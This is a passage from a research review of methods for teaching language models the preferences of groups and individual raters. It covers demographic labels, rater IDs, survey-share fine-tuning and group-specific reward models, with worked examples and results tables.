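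Researchers could test this properly with the game's records. Some players gave their gender, sexual orientation, race, politics and country, and the company that runs the site shares the data on request. Researchers could fine-tune one model with these labels and another without them, then see whether the first predicts new players' choices better. A small machine-learning model that Fettach and colleagues trained on players' choices, without group labels, scored 19.8%, so there is some room for the labels to help.

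## What helps a model learn the preferences of a group or a person?

When Brand and colleagues put gender and income labels in GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, the model hardly used them. Training GPT-4.1 on balanced samples of ethnic groups didn't reliably make it work better for minorities. Commercial services offer few ways to find out why. Researchers can train open-weight models to predict one person's ratings, or the share of a group that chooses each answer, and can repeat the training enough times to rule out chance.

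### Demographic labels and individual raters

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared the effects of giving a model a rater's demographic traits and giving it the rater's identity. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, for a total of 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

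On new texts rated by people from the training data, demographic details improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographic details to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. Each result is an average over 30 training runs, and a smaller check with Mistral 7B on two of the tasks showed the same pattern.

The demographic details helped with people in the training data, but for new people they gave almost no improvement over the text alone. This is because some descriptions identified a single person. The intimacy dataset had 16 White women aged 18–24 with a college degree, but only one multiracial man aged 40–44 with a college degree, so the model could use his description to learn his habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the details helped most for people with unique descriptions and little for those with the most common ones.

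An ID number means nothing by itself, but it lets the model connect one person's ratings with one another. In four of the datasets, the model trained on about 29 to 35 ratings per person, and in the safety dataset on 244. A demographic label connects the ratings of people who may have little in common. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and women's average is 0.2 points higher than men's. With equal numbers of men and women, gender explains less than 3% of the variation between people:

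(0.2 / 2)² / 0.6² = 0.01 / 0.36 = 0.028

With enough ratings, an ID number could capture all of it.

Some of that advantage may disappear in pairwise comparisons. An ID number lets the model learn that a rater gives everything a high score, but this leniency doesn't affect which of two captions the rater prefers. Orlikowski and colleagues' results don't separate leniency from taste, so knowing who the judge is might help less in choosing between jokes.

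The finding about new people also has a weakness. How much a model can learn about demographic differences depends on the number of people, however many ratings each one gives, and the intimacy training set for this test had only 182. If half were men and half women, and they varied as in the example, the estimated gender gap would have a standard error of 0.09 points, nearly half the gap. There was still almost no gain with the sentiment training set, which had 1,036 people, but its ten most common profiles are all White people aged 50 to 79. Fleisig and colleagues had earlier found that demographics helped more than ID numbers, and it is unclear why the results differ.

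### Training on a group's answers

A label such as "Republican" can help a model predict a group's opinions even when it is little help in predicting one member's, because individual differences average out. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict groups' answers to opinion surveys. Their dataset, SubPOP, records how 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people earning less than $30,000, each answered 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, which gives about 70,000 combinations of group and question.

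Each training example names a group and asks one question. The target is the share of the group that chose each answer, so the loss for an example is

L = Σ p_group(a) log( p_group(a) / p_model(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The loss is zero when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares.

Suh and colleagues measured success with the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far a model would have to move its predicted answers along the scale to match people's. Here is an invented example with four ordered answers:

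| | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Model (%) | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| People, running total (%) | 20 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Model, running total (%) | 40 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The running totals differ by 20, 10, 0 and 0 percentage points, so the distance is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 steps. Dividing by the three steps between the first and last answers gives 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If people said "very likely", predicting "very unlikely" gives three times the distance of predicting "somewhat likely", whereas simple accuracy would count each as one mistake.

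The table shows average distances on questions that weren't in the training data. The Pew questions cover some new topics, and the General Social Survey comes from a different organisation.

| Source of the answers | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
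| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

After fine-tuning, the 7B model was clearly better than the prompted 70B model. The paper reports that fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 46% on the Pew questions and by 39% to 42% on the others. When each of its four models is compared with its own best prompt, the published scores give slightly smaller reductions of 32% to 40% and 34% to 42%, respectively.

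Training on the share of each group that chose each answer mattered a great deal. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on each group's most popular answer, the distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, not much better than prompting. The amount of data mattered less. A quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times the full set to reduce the distance from 0.096 to 0.07.

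### Group differences or a better average?

A model could make these gains by learning either what distinguishes the groups or how Americans in general answer surveys. The results for groups absent from training fit either explanation. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, yet Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18–29 and from 0.195 to 0.115 for those over 65. Both drops are about as large as those for the groups it had trained on.

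Suh and colleagues swapped the group labels to test whether the models used them. A model that uses the labels should match real college graduates' answers better when given their label than when given the label for people who didn't finish high school. The prompted model showed no such pattern. The fine-tuned model did, so it had learned to use the labels. Its errors also tended to grow with the difference in education between the labeled group and the group whose answers it was compared with, even though it had trained on only two of the six education levels.

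This still doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels. If a typical group's answers were 0.05 away from the average of all groups, a model that ignored the labels and predicted this average perfectly would score 0.05, better than any of the fine-tuned models. Training a second model on the same data without labels would directly measure how much the labels helped. Checking the model against the whole population's answers wouldn't measure this, because a model that swapped the answers of two equally large groups would still get the total right, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

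Some of the improvement on surveys may not come from learning opinions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to predict how the American public as a whole answers Pew questions. On new questions, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model less confident, by the same amount on every question, reduced the distance to 0.17. This adjustment achieved more than half of the improvement without changing which answer the model predicts is most popular.

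Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. It improved on other topics in all but one combination, which is consistent with much of the gain coming from correcting overconfidence. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, so the model probably learned something about opinions too. Jo started from a chat model, and chat models tend to be overconfident. Suh and colleagues mostly started from models without chat training, so correcting overconfidence may explain less of their gain.

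### A baseline that is hard to beat

When some people have already answered a question, a simpler way to predict what others would say is to use the answers already collected. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) includes this baseline in a comparison of training methods. It uses samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large European, Chinese and global surveys to estimate the full survey's answers for each group with the same combination of five or six traits. The distances it reports can exceed 1, so they can't be compared with the ones above.

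| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 0.786 | 0.942 | 0.879 |
| The sample's own answers | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Fine-tuned on answer shares, as in SubPOP | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Also trained on differences between groups | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Fine-tuning on answer shares did much better than prompting, but it beat the sample's own answers by only 10% to 12% with the Qwen models and did worse than them with Llama. Across the five surveys, it improved on the sample's answers for 48% to 63% of groups.

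The baseline doesn't undermine SubPOP's main result, because it relies on existing answers and a new question has none. In a separate test on new questions, with whole countries as the groups, Huang and colleagues found that SubPOP-style training reduced the distance by 13% to 30% compared with a basic prompt.

The paper's own method adds a second round of training, aimed at differences between groups. It first estimates how the model's answers shift when a single trait changes, for example from rural to urban, using all the groups that differ only in that trait. It then applies this shift to one group's answers and trains the model to give the result for the other group. This training changes only the prediction for the smaller group in each pair, since small groups have the least reliable data. The method improved on the sample for 94% to 99% of groups and needed 53% to 69% less human data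 for similar accuracy.

This is good evidence that a model can learn group differences when the training targets them. However, the method works best when a trait has the same effect in every group, for example when living in a city changes young people's answers as much as old people's. That may not be true of taste in jokes. A conventional regression can also use data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones, so it would be a stronger baseline than the raw sample.

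### Subgroup values in Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied moral, political and religious values using 2,012 Singaporeans' answers to the World Values Survey. They defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion or a pair of these, and asked models to predict each group's most common answer to 214 questions. With only a persona prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted the answer correctly 57.4% of the time.

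They then fine-tuned open-weight models on 50 of the groups and tested them on the other 48, which were new combinations such as Chinese Buddhists. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4%. But the questions were the same in training and testing, and many of the same people contributed to both. A model could do well on Chinese Buddhists by memorizing how Chinese people and Buddhists had each answered, or even how most Singaporeans had. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer. A useful benchmark would be a rule that gives every group the nation's most common answer.

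Before fine-tuning, the models were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was higher, but the gap between groups was wider when measured by how far off each answer was. Unequal amounts of training data can't easily explain this, because the data covered the same 214 questions for every training group. Suh and colleagues, by contrast, found similar gains for all 22 groups in their study, which they attribute to having equal data for each group.

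The disparity can widen even when every group benefits, because Tan and colleagues measure gaps relative to the size of the errors. Suppose two groups' errors fall from 0.20 and 0.24 to 0.10 and 0.13. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03, but it grows from 17% to 23% of the larger error.

### National preferences between chatbot responses

Unlike a survey respondent, who gives opinions, a caption judge has to choose between two texts. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used similar data from PRISM, the dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. It trained separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, each starting as a copy of a "global" reward model already trained on other people's preferences.

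They tested each national model on all of its country's held-out pairs, then on only the pairs where the person's choice differed from the global model's. The original global model scores zero on the second set by definition. The table shows averages over the seven countries for the smaller of their two starting models.

| Training | All pairs (%) | Pairs where the person and global model differ (%) |
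|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Only pairs where they differ | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| Tuned filtering and weighting | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised overall accuracy by 3.6 points, the net result of a larger gain and a loss. The global model was wrong on about 41% of pairs. Fine-tuning corrected 27.4% of those, which added about 11 points, so it must have lost nearly 8 points on pairs the global model got right.

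Training only on the pairs where they differed pushed the model towards doing the opposite of the global one. It got 63.0% of such pairs right but kept only about 35% of the global model's correct answers. Oh and colleagues got the best overall result by removing many of the pairs on which the person and the global model agreed, and reducing the influence of strong disagreements. If the global model scores the rejected response higher by d, the pair's weight is

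W = e^(−d/β)

With β set to 1, a difference of two points reduces the weight to 0.14. This limits the effect of careless choices on the model, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn a country's most distinctive preferences.

The differing pairs resemble contested pairs, but each compares a single person's choice with a model's. Some therefore reflect that person's quirks or the global model's mistakes, so the 27.4% doesn't measure how well the model learned national taste. The test sets also contain few people. Every country had more than 20 participants, but only 15% were set aside for testing, which is six people in a country with 40.

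A stronger starting model had less room to improve. With Tülu 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, and the best variant reached 63.0%. The smaller model gained more, but it may have learned about PRISM's conversations in general rather than national taste. Testing the Chilean model on Mexicans' choices would help to distinguish the two.

### Separate models and small groups

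A model can match a group's answers to single questions without learning which answers tend to go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested OpinionGPT, which has a separate LoRA adapter for each group, trained on posts from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. On 193 questions from the World Values Survey, these models came closer than persona prompts to the groups' answers on single questions. Persona prompts were slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, but neither method did this well. Each correlation is based on only ten groups, so the small difference may not mean much. A humour model could similarly learn how many people like puns and how many like dark jokes, but not whether they are the same people.

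Separate models also work less well when groups are small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examine MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a reward model for each group and then trains a language model to satisfy the least satisfied group. Suppose caption X gives the majority a benefit of 9 and the minority 2, while caption Y gives them 6 and 5. If the majority is 70% of readers, X has the higher average, 6.9 against 5.7, but MaxMin-RLHF favors Y because its lowest benefit is 5, compared with 2 for X.

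The rule requires comparing benefits between groups. Pairwise choices don't allow this, because adding ten points to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group seems worst off. The rule also depends on an accurate reward model for the smallest group. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. The method served the minority poorly until that group made up about 20% of the data.

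Mukherjee and colleagues propose that groups share part of the reward model. It learns a set of traits from everyone's choices, and each group has its own weights for them:

score for group u = w₁ᵤ × trait 1 + w₂ᵤ × trait 2 + … + w_Kᵤ × trait K

A separate model might need to learn 4,096 numbers for each group, but with eight shared traits, a minority's data only has to determine eight weights. A separate model's error depends on how much data its own group provides, whereas the shared model draws on all groups' data. The shared model beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate. But the preferences in the film-review experiment were invented, and real groups may not differ in ways that a few shared traits can describe.

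Oh and colleagues note that a related method, PAL, treats each person as a mixture of several typical tastes and can adapt to new users from a few examples. Researchers have tested such methods mainly on synthetic data and choices between images, and they report average accuracy rather than results for each group.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Main drawback | Evidence from real people |
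|---|---|---|---|
| Group label in the input | Choices or answer shares for each group | The model may ignore the label | Works for survey answers in SubPOP; adds little for individuals in Orlikowski and colleagues |
| ID number in the input | Dozens of ratings per person | Can't help with new people | Large gains on five rating tasks |
| Past choices in the input | Some choices from each new user | Longer, costlier prompts | The most useful information about new raters in Sorensen and colleagues |
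| Separate model for each group | Enough choices from every group | Small groups get poor models | Gains of 0.3 to 3.6 points in Oh and colleagues |
| Shared traits with group weights | Group labels and a custom reward model | Assumes that groups differ in a few ways | Film-review test used invented preferences |
| Worst-group training | An accurate reward model for each group | May lower average satisfaction | Film-review test used invented preferences |

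A group can also have a record of past choices. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) used 5% of the survey data to build a values profile for each of 22 American groups. Putting this profile in the prompt generally gave better predictions of a group's most likely answer than putting in the group's name.

Another way to use fewer human labels is to have a model label more of the data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations using up to 500 human choices, then used it to label as many as 50,000 more pairs. According to an AI judge, models trained on these labels did better than models trained on the 500 choices alone. These experiments used standard datasets, not the preferences of particular groups. On PRISM, which records people's backgrounds, preferred and rejected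 responses were easier to tell apart inside models that had not yet had chat training. Suh and colleagues similarly found that, after fine-tuning, a chat version of Llama 2 did worse on the General Social Survey than the original version (a distance of 0.148 versus 0.121, where lower is better). Commercial customers usually have to start from a chat model.

They can still use several of these methods. An ordinary training file can include group labels, ID numbers and past choices. It can also represent answer shares by repeating examples. If 70% of a group prefers caption A, the file can include the pair ten times, with A as the answer seven times and B three times. Suh and colleagues used 100 copies of each question in this way and got a distance of 0.107, almost as good as the 0.106 from training on the shares directly.

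A model that learns to match people's answers may become a worse writer. Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. When asked for a joke afterwards, the model consistently gave the set-up and stopped before the punchline. This matters little for a judge that only has to answer A or B, but it is a reason to use a separate model for writing.

The choice of method also affects how to collect the votes. A budget of 5,600 votes could pay for 35 choices from each of 160 people, about as many per person as in most of Orlikowski and colleagues' datasets. That would suit a model of individual taste but give a less reliable picture of groups. If the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1, the 5,600 votes are worth only about 1,270 independent ones for estimating an average:

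5,600 / (1 + 34 × 0.1) = 1,273

Collecting one vote from each of 5,600 people would give much better group averages, but too few votes from any one person to learn that person's taste.
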